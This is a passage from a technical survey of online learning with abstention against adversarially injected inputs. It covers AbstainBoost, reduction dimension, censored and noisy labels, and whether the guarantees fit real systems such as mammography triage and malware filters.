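Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule in a class that best fits any given labelled data. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In 2024 Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed testable learning with distribution shift, which gives the learner the coarser choice of rejecting the whole test set or accepting it and labelling every input. The learner's error rate on the test set must be low if it accepts, and it must accept with high probability if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

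This made efficient algorithms possible for linear rules when the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithms assume nothing about the test inputs. But an attacker who adds enough strange inputs can make the learner reject the ordinary ones as well. In the online model, the learner can abstain on an injected input and still answer the next one.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole sets of inputs, which looks easier, is just as hard as sorting individual inputs, up to polynomial factors in running time, if the learner must handle every training distribution.

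A learner that can reject individual inputs can also judge a whole test set, by counting how many inputs it would reject and turning down the set if there are too many. The other direction starts with a learner that judges whole sets and uses $m$ inputs. If it accepts the test set, its labels are good enough and no individual inputs need rejecting. If it rejects the set, it has told a set of test inputs apart from a set of training inputs. When the training inputs are replaced with test inputs one at a time, the chance of acceptance falls by a constant amount over the $m$ replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by about $1/m$. That replacement gives a weak test for whether a single input came from the test set.

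Klivans and colleagues combine many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions, and run the original learner again in each one. They stop dividing a region in any of three cases:

- The learner accepts there, so they use its labels.
- Almost no training inputs fall there, so they reject everything in it.
- Almost no test inputs fall there, so any label will do.

Standard methods for combining weak tests don't work here because they reweight the data. A learner that accepts the reweighted data may still label the original test set poorly.

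The construction runs in polynomial time, but it isn't practical. For $m = 1{,}000$ and an error rate of 1%, the procedure that sorts inputs into regions would have millions of layers. Earlier work had shown that efficiently rejecting individual inputs, even for rules that only require several conditions to hold at once, would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe has no efficient solution. The proof matters mainly because the equivalence extends this result to rejecting whole sets. Efficient algorithms for linear rules therefore probably need assumptions about the training distribution.

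Klivans and colleagues found a way around this obstacle for learners that can ask for the correct label of any point before the test inputs arrive. For a linear rule whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner asks for the labels of many random points, reverses the sign of those on the negative side, and averages them all. The result is a vector almost perpendicular to the boundary, which the learner uses to estimate where the boundary lies. It then answers only for inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the error in the estimate can't change their label. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner rescales the space to spread them out and repeats the process on those it hasn't yet covered.

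With high probability, this learner is right about every input it accepts, and it rejects at most an $\varepsilon$ fraction of clean inputs. It doesn't need to see the test set, so it could also label a stream one input at a time. It would then make no mistakes and have at most $\varepsilon T$ charged abstentions in expectation, even if the attacker watched its answers. But someone has to correctly label the points it asks about, which is hard for images because a random point in the space of all possible images looks like static.

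## What if the attacker reacts to the learner?

A spammer who can see which messages get through can use this to write the next ones. In the model, such a spammer is an adaptive attacker. The weighted-history learner keeps its limit on mistakes against an adaptive attacker but loses its limit on charged abstentions.

### Why the clean inputs can't be replayed

In the proof for an oblivious attacker, a position in a history is bad if the learner would abstain on the input there if it arrived last. The proof limits the number of bad positions, then reorders the clean inputs and leaves the injections unchanged.

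An adaptive attacker's injections would also change if the clean inputs arrived in a different order. For example, the earlier attacker copies each clean input right after it arrives. If the clean inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ arrive in that order, the history up to $c$ is $a, a, b, b, c$. In the reverse order, the history up to $a$ is $c, c, b, b, a$. These are two different collections of inputs, so the number of bad positions in one doesn't limit the number in the other.

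In the earlier example, where none of a million subfolders contains the file, a history of this kind has at most one bad position, because every other input has a copy. But that position is always the newest one. With $\beta = 0.001$, an oblivious attacker can make the learner abstain on the 10,000th clean input with probability at most 20%, and the copying attacker raises that probability to 99%.

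### Guarantees that survive

The $d \log T$ bound of Blanchard and colleagues for a known clean distribution holds against adaptive attackers because its proof does not reorder the inputs. When the distribution is unknown, the 2023 algorithms for VC dimension 1 and for rectangles also keep their guarantees against such attackers. Their proofs count attackable inputs, those on which some set of injections would make the learner abstain, so they allow for injections that change with the order. Under the weighted-history rule, every subfolder in the example is attackable, because the attacker can copy all the others. The 2023 algorithm for VC dimension 1 instead counts past inputs whose labels are not settled by any label of 1, so a copy labelled 0 raises that count and makes the learner more likely to answer.

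For VC dimension 1, this algorithm can keep mistakes to order $T^\alpha$ and charged abstentions to order $T^{1-\alpha}\log T$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Yu and Blanchard note that this matches their lower bound up to the logarithmic factor. For half-planes, Edelman and Goel's $T^{2/3}$ bound holds against adaptive attackers for the same reason. Each of these methods depends on the structure of a particular kind of class.

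### One candidate for every possible set of clean rounds

Yu and Blanchard found a more general method. A learner can estimate shattering probabilities from a trusted sample of clean inputs. The stream contains such a sample, but the learner doesn't know which rounds are clean. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs one candidate learner for every possible choice of rounds, and each candidate treats the inputs from its rounds as a trusted sample. Because the candidates cover every choice, one of them has the correct rounds even if the attacker decides as it goes which rounds to leave clean.

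Each candidate also includes a guess at the labels in its chosen rounds, so it can answer in those rounds while it collects its sample. With three sample inputs and ten rounds, there are 120 choices of rounds and eight ways to label each choice, which makes 960 candidates. For 1,000 sample inputs and a million rounds, the number of candidates has about 3,700 digits. The error bounds depend on the logarithm of this number, which is roughly proportional to the sample size.

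The learner now has to answer nearly as often as the right candidate does, without repeating the wrong candidates' mistakes. AbstainBoost ignores any candidate that has made $M$ mistakes, where $M$ is more than the right one can make. A candidate that is still in use after answering far more than $M$ times must have been right nearly every time. For example, if $M$ is 1,000, a candidate still in use after 100,000 answers has been right at least 99% of the time. Candidates that seldom answer are riskier to follow, so the learner disregards the first $s$ answers of each candidate and follows a majority of the rest. It does this in layers, each for a different number of answering candidates, and can lose up to $s$ of the right candidate's answers in each layer.

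We ignore factors of $d$ and $\log T$ here. To keep the right candidate's charged abstentions to $\varepsilon T$, the sample needs about $1/\varepsilon$ inputs. The logarithm of the number of candidates is then also about $1/\varepsilon$, and so is the number of layers. The disregarded answers add $s/\varepsilon$ abstentions, and the learner makes about $T/(\varepsilon s)$ mistakes. Setting $\varepsilon = T^{-\alpha}$ and $s = T^{1-2\alpha}$ gives order $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and order $T^{1-\alpha}$ charged abstentions. The $T^{3/4}$ rate comes from this trade-off.

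### Reduction dimension

Even the right candidate can fail against an adaptive attacker, because an attacker that has seen the candidate's sample can make the candidate's version space depend on that sample.

Suppose the right candidate's sample consists of 1,000 of the million subfolders, and the attacker injects those 1,000 again. If the candidate uses every label, it then has labels for its whole sample. It estimates that a clean input has no chance of landing in the disagreement region, although the true chance is 99.9%. It therefore switches to the disagreement rule and abstains on nearly every new subfolder.

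Yu and Blanchard prevent this in two steps. First, each candidate uses a label to narrow its version space only after a mistake. The right candidate makes few mistakes, so few labelled inputs affect its version space. Second, they require the sample to give good estimates for every version space that so few labels could produce, including the one the attacker would most like. A moderate sample is enough if those version spaces don't differ in too many ways on it.

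Reduction dimension measures how many different sets of labellings can remain after a few labels are fixed. Given $n$ inputs, suppose we fix labels for at most $\ell$ inputs, which need not be among the $n$, and keep only the functions in the class that agree with them. The remaining functions produce some set of labellings of the $n$ inputs. The class has $\ell$-reduction dimension $D$ if, for any $n \ge D$ inputs, at most $n^D$ different sets can arise this way.

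A threshold can label 100 inputs on a line in 101 ways, one for each place where the labels can switch from 0 to 1. If we impose labels elsewhere on the line, the places that remain possible form an unbroken range, or there are none if the labels contradict each other. There are 5,151 such ranges, so 5,152 sets can arise, including the empty set, however many labels we impose. For $n$ inputs the number is $(n+1)(n+2)/2 + 1$. This is at most $n^3$ once $n$ is at least 3, so $D = 3$ is enough.

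For linear rules in $p$ dimensions, Yu and Blanchard prove that $D$ is at most of order $p^2\ell$. The possible labellings depend only on the relative positions of the $n$ inputs and the $\ell$ labelled points, and the signs of certain determinants describe these positions. The determinants are polynomials in the $p\ell$ coordinates of the labelled points, and a theorem by Hugh Warren limits how many sign patterns they can have. Classes of VC dimension 1 have a reduction dimension of $\ell$ plus a constant.

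The paper gives $4p+1$ as the reduction dimension for rectangles, whatever $\ell$ is, but this can't be right. The proof treats a label of 0 as a separate restriction on each coordinate, although a point can lie outside a rectangle in just one coordinate. Counting the possible orderings of the coordinates gives an upper bound of order $p\ell$, so the reduction dimension is still finite.

Finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee finite reduction dimension. Suppose the inputs are infinitely many documents and all finite lists of documents. Each rule gives label 1 to one document and one list, and the document is never on the list. The VC dimension is 2, because no rule gives label 1 to three inputs. Learning that a list has label 1 rules out exactly the documents on it. For any $n$ documents, the set of labellings that remain possible can therefore be any of $2^n$ different sets, depending on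 which list has label 1. This number exceeds $n^D$ for every fixed $D$ once $n$ is large, so the reduction dimension is infinite. The proof doesn't cover this class, but the class may still be learnable, because the attacker has to fix the target before the first round and so can't choose the list with label 1 to match the learner's sample.

### Short lists instead of whole samples

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues improved both the candidates and the way of combining them. In AbstainBoost, a larger sample improves the right candidate but multiplies the number of wrong ones. The newer method removes most of the harm from the extra wrong candidates.

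The new candidate is the learner described earlier. For each label, it computes the share of the potential that would remain if that label were given, averaged over blocks of its sample. It abstains if this average is more than about 3/4 for both labels.

If we pick a block at random, then pick one of its shattered sets with probability proportional to its weight in the potential, this average share is the probability that the new label would leave that set shattered. A candidate can therefore estimate the average from a short list of sets picked this way. The length of the list depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the sample.

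A list of order $D\log(dD)$ sets, each with at most $d$ inputs, is accurate to within 1/64. Finite reduction dimension also ensures that one list works for every new input the attacker might choose. After a mistake, the version space changes, so the candidate needs a new list. The earlier limit was 2,141 mistakes for $d = 10$ and a million rounds, so 2,142 lists are enough for one sample.

A candidate now needs only its lists and a starting time, so a larger sample doesn't increase the number of candidates. The right candidate can begin with a small sample and double it repeatedly as clean inputs arrive, starting again from the full class each time. This keeps its expected number of charged abstentions over the whole run to order $dD\log^2 T$.

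### Combining the candidates by weight

The new scheme replaces AbstainBoost's layers with a single weight for each candidate. All weights start equal and add up to 1. The learner chooses a small share $\kappa$ and a small reward $\gamma$ in advance, and does the following in each round:

1. **Abstain.** It adds up the weight of the candidates behind each label. If both labels have less than a share $\kappa$ of the total weight, it abstains.
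2. **Reward.** After abstaining, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that did answer by $1+\gamma$.
3. **Halve.** If it didn't abstain, it answers with the label that has more weight behind it. When the correct label appears, it halves the weight of every candidate that gave the wrong one.

Suppose 100 candidates have equal weight and $\kappa$ is 5%. If three answer 0, one answers 1 and the rest abstain, the learner abstains and those four gain weight. If instead eight answer 0 and one answers 1, the learner answers 0. If 0 is wrong, the eight lose half their weight and the total weight falls by 4%.

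The right candidate starts with such a tiny share that, without the reward, it could answer correctly in every round and the learner would never use its answers. The reward brings the candidate closer to the share it needs each time the learner ignores its answer.

The proof compares the right candidate's weight with the total. Let $L$ be the number of candidates, $M$ a limit on the right one's mistakes, and $a$ the number of rounds in which it answers but the learner abstains. A mistake by the learner means that at least a share $\kappa$ of the weight was behind the wrong label, so the total falls by a factor of at least $1-\kappa/2$. When the learner abstains, less than a share $2\kappa$ of the weight earns the reward. Since one candidate can't outweigh the total,

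$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^a}{L\,2^M} \;\le\; (1+2\kappa\gamma)^T\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)^{\text{mistakes}}.$$

Write $R = 1 + \ln L + M\ln 2$. If $R$ is at most $2\kappa T$, setting $\gamma = R/(2\kappa T)$ gives

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{4R}{\kappa} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \le 8\kappa T.$$

Both limits hold on every run, so they hold even if the attacker adapts to the learner. With extra abstentions kept within $\varepsilon T$, the learner makes order $(M + \log L)/\varepsilon$ mistakes, compared with order $(M+\log T)(\log L)^2/\varepsilon$ for the layers of AbstainBoost.

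### The bounds, and their size

Together these changes give a learner for every class with finite reduction dimension. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and a constant $C$ that the theorem doesn't specify,

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{C\,d^2 D\log^4(2T)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le \varepsilon T + C\,dD\log^2(2T).$$

Here $D$ is the reduction dimension for an $\ell$ of order $d\log T$. For linear rules in $p$ dimensions, $d$ is $p+1$ and $D$ is at most of order $p^3\log T$. Blanchard and colleagues state the result for linear rules as a trade-off for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

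$$\text{mistakes of order } T^\alpha + p^5\log^5 T, \qquad \text{charged abstentions of order } p^5\,T^{1-\alpha}\log^5 T.$$

This is optimal up to factors in $p$ and $\log T$, because the lower bounds for oblivious attackers also apply here. AbstainBoost needed $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes for the same power of $T$ in the abstentions.

At $\alpha = 1/2$, the abstention bound is $F\sqrt T$, where $F = p^5\log^5 T$. Choosing $\varepsilon = \sqrt{F/T}$ is better because it makes the main term of each bound $\sqrt{FT}$, so the total contains $\sqrt F$ instead of $F$.

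Even so, the bounds are far too large for runs of ordinary length. With $p = 10$ and a million rounds, $F$ is about 50 billion. If we set the unknown constants to 1, the two main terms add up to about 450 million errors. Their sum falls below the number of rounds only when $T$ reaches almost ten trillion. A filter that receives a million messages a day would take about 26,000 years to process that many. For half-planes, the same calculation gives about 390 million rounds, or a little over a year.

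The method is also infeasible to run. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the formula for the number of candidates gives a number with about 2.6 million digits, even if each list has only one shattered set. If there were instead one candidate for every subset of the million rounds, the number of candidates would have only about 301,000 digits, so the short lists reduce the number of candidates only in much longer runs.

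### The unsolved case

Nobody knows whether a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension $d$ against an adaptive attacker when the clean distribution is unknown. Yu and Blanchard ask for a learner whose mistakes and charged abstentions both stay below $T^c$ times a polynomial in $d$, for some $c$ less than 1. Blanchard and colleagues still list the general case as open.

Yu and Blanchard expect finite VC dimension to be enough against attackers that react to the learner, as it is against oblivious ones, and they know of no natural class with infinite reduction dimension. The lower bounds all use oblivious attackers, so they don't show whether reacting to the learner makes any class harder.

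Solving the problem for a learner that starts with a clean sample much smaller than $T$ would be enough, even if the attacker can see the sample. If a sample of about $\sqrt T$ inputs let such a learner keep both kinds of error to order $T^{3/4}$ or less, with only about $\sqrt T$ mistakes, the weighting scheme could run a candidate for every possible sample. The total error would then be of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, without any trusted data. It is hard to get reliable estimates from the sample, though, when the attacker can choose its injections to make them wrong.

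## What if correct labels are hidden or wrong?

So far, the learners for an unknown clean distribution have seen the correct label after every round, even when they abstained. In practice, the correct label often stays unknown after an abstention. For example, if a moderation system holds back a post and nobody reviews it, the system never learns whether the post was harmless. Under censored feedback, the learner sees the label only in rounds where it answers. This restriction changes the error rates very little in long runs, but a single wrong label can invalidate most of the guarantees.

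Hidden labels don't affect the learner that knows the clean distribution, because it learns only from its mistakes and sees a label after each one.

### Why storing only the revealed labels fails

When the distribution is unknown, the weighted-history learner needs a history of labelled inputs. If it stores only the inputs whose labels it receives, it fails in the example with one file among a million subfolders. The potential starts at 1, which is too low for the learner to guess, so it abstains on the first subfolder, receives no label and stores nothing. The same happens in every later round.

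Starting with a few labels wouldn't repair the proof. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, the learner's own decisions would determine which inputs enter the history. The newest input might then be of a kind that rarely gets stored, so the random-order argument would fail.

### Keeping the inputs without their labels

In their solution, the learner stores every input without its label and keeps a version space $V$, which it narrows only after mistakes. The learner's potential is the total weight of all sets of past inputs that $V$ shatters. The age weights and the 3/4 cut-off stay the same.

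In the file example with equal weights and $\beta = 0.001$, $V$ shatters each of the first $m$ different subfolders but no pair of them, so the potential after those $m$ subfolders is $1 + 0.001m$. For a new subfolder, label 0 would leave the potential unchanged and label 1 would reduce it to 1. The learner abstains on the first 334 subfolders and then answers 0, although it hasn't received any labels.

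Since every input enters the history, the random-order argument works again for any version space chosen in advance. But $V$ depends on which inputs caused mistakes, and so on the order of the clean inputs, which means the proof has to cover every version space that could arise. With $m$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, there are about $T^m$ possible version spaces, which adds a term of order $m \log T$ to the analysis. Over a whole run, $m$ could be of order $\beta T$, which would make this term too large.

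The learner therefore resets $V$ to the full class every $d\ln(T+1)/\beta$ rounds, while keeping the stored inputs. This limits $m$ to order $d \log T$, but makes the learner forget what it had ruled out. In the file example, the resets divide a million rounds into 73 periods. An attacker can inject the subfolder with the file once per period, and the learner will answer 0 each time, making 73 mistakes instead of one.

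For $\beta$ up to 1 and an oblivious attacker, the guarantee is

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{4\beta T}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le C\left(\frac d\beta + d\ln^3(2T)\right),$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $d = 10$, a million rounds and $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$, the mistake bound is about 44,000, roughly twice the bound under full feedback. The term $d\ln^3(2T)$ comes from covering all the version spaces. At this length it is about 30,500, while $d/\beta$ is only 3,200, and it stays the larger of the two until the run reaches about a billion rounds. In longer runs the total is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which is the best possible order even when every label is visible.

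Under full feedback, the guarantee also covered a fixed archive arriving in shuffled order. It is still unknown whether this is true under censored feedback, because the new proof uses the independence of the clean inputs.

Yu and Blanchard had already shown how to handle adaptive attackers without the hidden labels. Each of their candidate learners needs labels only after its own mistakes, so they gave each one a list of guessed update rounds and labels, and one candidate has the right list. Blanchard and colleagues' later method uses the same idea, and its bounds change only by a constant factor. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, each list can contain up to 42,820 guesses.

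### One false label

Suppose the true threshold is 0.6 and clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The learner is given this distribution and uses the potential with $\beta$ set to one million. The attacker injects 0.2 with the false label 1, as a spammer might mark their own message as legitimate. The learner correctly predicts 0, but because of the false label it counts this as a mistake and removes every threshold above 0.2, including the true one.

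Then the clean input 0.4 arrives. All remaining thresholds give it label 1, but its correct label is 0, so the version space is now empty. The potential is zero whichever label the learner considers, and the published rule doesn't abstain when this happens. It breaks the tie the same way each time, so it gives every later input the same label. It is wrong on 40% of clean inputs if that label is 0 and on 60% if it is 1. Over a million clean rounds, the learner makes at least about 400,000 mistakes, compared with at most 22 when all labels are correct.

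The disagreement rule is no safer, because after the false label it also answers 1 at 0.4, where all the remaining thresholds give that label. The proofs for both rules and the other guarantees for correctly labelled streams rely on the target staying in the version space.

### Labels flipped at random

Heinzler studied accidental label errors, where each label is flipped with a fixed probability $\eta$ below 1/2. The attacker still chooses inputs, but injected inputs get their labels in the same way as clean ones, so the attacker can't decide which labels are false. Since even the target disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels, Heinzler counts the learner's mistakes minus the target's.

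The learner knows the clean distribution and $\eta$. It applies the disagreement rule to thresholds, but updates the version space only in batches:

1. It divides the disagreement region into three parts with equal probability under the clean distribution.
2. It waits until $M$ inputs, clean or injected, have landed in the middle part.
3. It works out how often each remaining threshold disagrees with those $M$ labels, and removes any threshold whose error rate exceeds the lowest by more than $\Delta$.
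4. It starts again with the smaller region.

Wherever the true threshold is, at least half of the $M$ inputs lie on one side of it. Every threshold in the outer third of the region on that side disagrees with the true threshold on all of those inputs, so removing these thresholds shrinks the region by a third. If the learner accepted inputs from anywhere in the region, an attacker could place them all near one end, where they would provide little information about the rest.

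With $M = 16\ln T/(1-2\eta)^2$ and $\Delta = (1-2\eta)/2$, Heinzler's theorem states that the expected number of excess mistakes is at most 1 and that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le 6M\,\frac{\ln\left(\frac{T}{12M} + \frac32\right)}{\ln(3/2)} + 1.$$

This grows like $\log^2 T$ for a fixed noise rate. The same argument holds when the flip probability varies between inputs, as long as it never exceeds $\eta$.

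However, the proof contains an error. Suppose the $M$ inputs split evenly around the true threshold. A threshold in an outer part then disagrees with the target on half of them, and its expected excess error rate is exactly $\Delta$. Whether the learner removes it is close to a coin flip, while the proof requires a probability of at least $1 - 1/T^2$. Halving $\Delta$ and doubling $M$ fixes this, at the expense of a larger bound. For a million rounds the abstention bounds are:

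| Flip probability $\eta$ | Charged abstentions, as stated | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,400 | 34,300 |
| 0.1 | 28,100 | 49,100 |
| 0.3 | 84,300 | 141,000 |
| 0.4 | 230,000 | 360,000 |

If the learner knows there is no noise, the ordinary disagreement rule is much better, with a bound of 29.

Dividing the region into three parts relies on thresholds lying on a line. Heinzler expects the method to extend to other classes of VC dimension 1 through their tree structure, but classes of higher VC dimension need a different approach. The usual way to compare hypotheses on noisy data assumes that a sample represents the clean distribution, but injected inputs can make the sample unrepresentative.

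Guessing inside the disagreement region is also harder with noise. An attacker could inject inputs only in the outer parts, so that the middle part never collects enough inputs for the learner to update. This does no harm if the learner abstains on the injected inputs, but a learner that guesses could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Heinzler drafts an algorithm that guesses, but does not settle when it should update.

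### When the attacker chooses the labels

Montasser allows arbitrary labels, even on clean inputs, and therefore bounds only the excess mistakes over the best rule in the class.

The method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where the lower rule never gives label 1 to an input that the upper rule labels 0. A bracket answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. For example, the thresholds 0.60 and 0.61 form a bracket that answers 0 below 0.60, answers 1 from 0.61 upwards and abstains in between. Whenever it answers, it matches every threshold between the two. An attacker can defeat a finite list of thresholds by injecting inputs between two neighbours, but the bracket formed by those neighbours abstains on these inputs.

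The learner divides the run into blocks of about $T^{1-\alpha}$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and abstains throughout the first block. At the start of each later block, it uses all earlier inputs, without their labels, to build a list of brackets, which are pairs of rules. Every rule in the class must lie between the two rules of some bracket on the list, and the two rules in each bracket must agree on every earlier input. In each round, the learner picks a bracket at random in proportion to its weight and uses that bracket's output. When the label appears, the learner lowers the weight of every bracket that gave the wrong answer.

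A false label can lower the weight of a good bracket, but it can't remove the bracket. The one around the best rule makes no more mistakes than that rule does, and the weighting keeps the learner's mistakes close to that number. Charged abstentions are rare because every bracket on the list would have answered on all earlier clean inputs. The bounds hold against adaptive attackers too:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess mistakes}] \lesssim \sqrt{T^{1+\alpha}\log N}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \lesssim T^{1-\alpha} + d_B\log^2 T.$$

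The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times", $N$ is the number of brackets needed in the worst case, and $d_B$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules used to build the brackets. With $\alpha = 1/3$, both error bounds grow like $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic and class-dependent factors. For thresholds over a million rounds, the main terms are about 37,000 excess mistakes and 10,000 charged abstentions, ignoring constant factors.

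The method is also useful when all labels are correct, because the mistake bound then falls to order $T^\alpha \log N$. For linear rules in ten dimensions over a million rounds, with $\alpha = 1/3$ and all constants set to 1, the two bounds total about 70,000 errors. A similar calculation for Blanchard and colleagues' method against adaptive attackers gave 450 million.

Comparing the learner with the best rule can make the guarantee too lenient. Suppose the attacker injects 500,000 inputs with labels chosen by coin flips, and the learner abstains on all of them. Any fixed rule gets about 250,000 of these wrong, so the learner could make 250,000 mistakes on clean inputs and still have no excess mistakes. Montasser's second theorem fixes this by counting the best rule's mistakes only in rounds where the learner answers. The theorem also holds under censored feedback. The bound on excess mistakes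 keeps the same order, but the second term of the abstention bound rises to $d_B^2\log^4 T$.

Heinzler's count has the same weakness, but the analysis doesn't use it. The learner agrees with the target whenever it answers, unless it has removed the target.

Montasser's results cover linear rules, their intersections, and neural networks with threshold units, but not every class of finite VC dimension. It is also unclear whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for arbitrary labels, since the lower bounds for correct labels are only of order $\sqrt T$.

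### More than two labels

All of these guarantees are for two labels. With correct labels and full feedback, they extend to any finite number of labels. To choose among eight labels, for example, we can write each label as three binary digits and run a separate learner for each digit. The combined learner abstains if any of the three does. It makes an error only when at least one of the three does, so its error bounds are at most the sums of their bounds. The VC dimensions in these bounds are those of the three classes of digit rules.

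To predict a number, we could choose several cut-offs and run a separate learner for each, predicting whether the number is at least that large. But the sum of the learners' bounds grows with the number of cut-offs. The guarantees proved for the injection model also don't measure the size of a numerical error, so an answer that is slightly off counts the same as one that is far off.

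## Which deployed systems meet the assumptions?

Many deployed systems can abstain. A processor can wait instead of guessing, a screening program can leave an image to a doctor, and a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. Most of the systems discussed here compute a confidence score and abstain when it is too low, and none runs the algorithms for the injection model. They also break several conditions that the proofs need, so the guarantees wouldn't hold even if they ran those algorithms.

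### Six conditions

The guarantees for correctly labelled streams need the following:

1. Labels are correct and arrive before the next input. A single false label can rule out the target for good. Late labels do damage too, because an attacker can repeat an input that the learner gets wrong until the first correction arrives. If labels take 1,000 rounds, one mistake can become 1,000.
2. Clean inputs arrive in random order, with no drift over time.
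3. The target belongs to a class that the learner knows, and the class has a finite VC dimension. If the true labels only roughly follow a rule in the class, the exceptions have the same effect as false labels.
4. There is a safe fallback when the learner abstains.
5. Abstaining on an attacker's input costs nothing.
6. The learner has enough computing power.

Montasser's brackets still work when labels are false or the target is outside the class, but only for some classes, and they don't help with the sixth condition. If the unknown constant is 1, the list for linear rules in ten dimensions over a million rounds would contain about $10^{70}$ brackets.

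The general methods typically take time exponential in the VC dimension, so the sixth condition fails for every system in the table. Whether the other five conditions hold depends on the system.

| Condition | Speculative execution | Medical triage | Content moderation | Malware and spam filters | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in time | mostly | no, some take years | only after review | for few inputs | rarely |
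| Random order | no | roughly | no | no | no |
| Target in a known class | no | unknown | no | unknown | no |
| Safe fallback | yes | yes, a doctor | mostly | yes, quarantine | often |
| Free to abstain on attacks | yes | no | no | no | nearly |

### Speculative execution

Blanchard and colleagues use branch guessing, technically called speculative execution, as their example. It fits the model's accounting better than the other systems do, because the processor has to evaluate the condition anyway and so gets the correct label whether it guessed or waited. Waiting is safe and no slower than never guessing, but current processors guess nearly all the time, and every wait loses time compared with them.

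A branch predictor's inputs fit the model less well. A loop that runs 100 times may take the same branch 99 times and then the other one, which is far from a random order. Two visits to a branch can also give the predictor identical inputs but have different outcomes, because the outcome depends on data that the predictor doesn't receive. No rule can then label every input correctly. The predictor also has only about a nanosecond to answer, which is too short to compute a potential.

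### Medical triage

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that defers to doctors. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening program. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the other 42% or so unclassified. If a radiologist using the AI judged a flagged examination unsuspicious, the software showed a warning and a prompt to look again. Two radiologists read every examination, including those the AI tagged as normal.

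With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled about the same number of women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the study wasn't randomized. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the resulting differences between the groups.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower, but 20 of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group would have been missed.

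A learner in this setting would have trouble getting correct labels in time. A biopsy can confirm a cancer soon after screening, but it may take years to find out that a negative result was wrong. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers ten breast centres in Norway. If the AI system had classed the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative, that group would have contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening. A learner that treated every negative screening result as correct could have stored up to 1,812 false labels, one for each interval cancer.

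Few people have a reason to attack a screening program. The unusual patients that Goel and colleagues had in mind need care as much as other patients do, so abstaining on them carries no penalty only if a specialist is available at no extra cost. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on software that drafts medical recommendations, warns that a system could delay care by abstaining too readily.

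The fallback may also have to handle most cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a classifier for images of the digestive tract. In a test where the image resolution changed, its accuracy was 68.3% when it answered every case, and 85.2% on the remaining cases when it deferred the least certain 75%. It still missed 39% of the abnormal cases among those it did not defer.

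### Malware, spam and moderation

Malware filters face attackers who choose what to submit. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested how well such filters abstain as Android apps change over time, but didn't simulate an attack on the filters.

Herzog and colleagues trained ten classifiers, plus four versions of a method called Transcendent, on 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. The classifiers then processed 157,012 apps from the next three years in date order. Each month, each classifier was updated with the correct labels for 400 apps, usually those it had classified with the least confidence. The researchers also set a confidence threshold for rejecting apps, chosen so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month, or about 11.7% of arrivals, over the previous six months.

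They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught. Two of the classifiers had two alternative confidence scores, which made 16 combinations in all. In nine of them, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps. The choice of score made a large difference. One classifier, HCC, had an F1 of 39.1% when it classified every app. On accepted apps, F1 fell to 25.8% with one score and rose to 43.2% with the other, although the predictions were the same. The second score also rejected more apps, 16.2% instead of 10.2%.

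Abstaining can lower a filter's F1 even when it reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 40 of 100 malicious apps, misses 60 and raises 40 false alarms, which makes 100 mistakes and an F1 of 44%. If it then abstains on 30 of its alarms, 20 of them correct and 10 false, it makes 90 mistakes, but F1 falls to 31% because it has withheld half its correct detections. If we treat the malware as injected and the harmless apps as clean, the total in the injection model is still 100, because it includes the 10 abstentions on harmless apps but not the 20 on malware.

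The confidence scores were also poor at finding errors. On average, the 400 least certain apps each month contained between 17% and 31% of that month's mistakes, compared with 11.7% for a random selection. Some classifiers had their highest error rates on the predictions they were most confident in. DRMD, which had the highest F1, was wrong on 13% of its most confident 1% of predictions, a higher error rate than it had over all apps.

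All 16 combinations also lost 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month, which is hard to reconcile with clean inputs in random order. The decline was mild or absent on three older datasets, where Herzog and colleagues ran fewer methods. The rejection threshold drifted too. Average rejection rates ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, so a team that planned for 11.7% could have received twice as many rejected apps as it expected.

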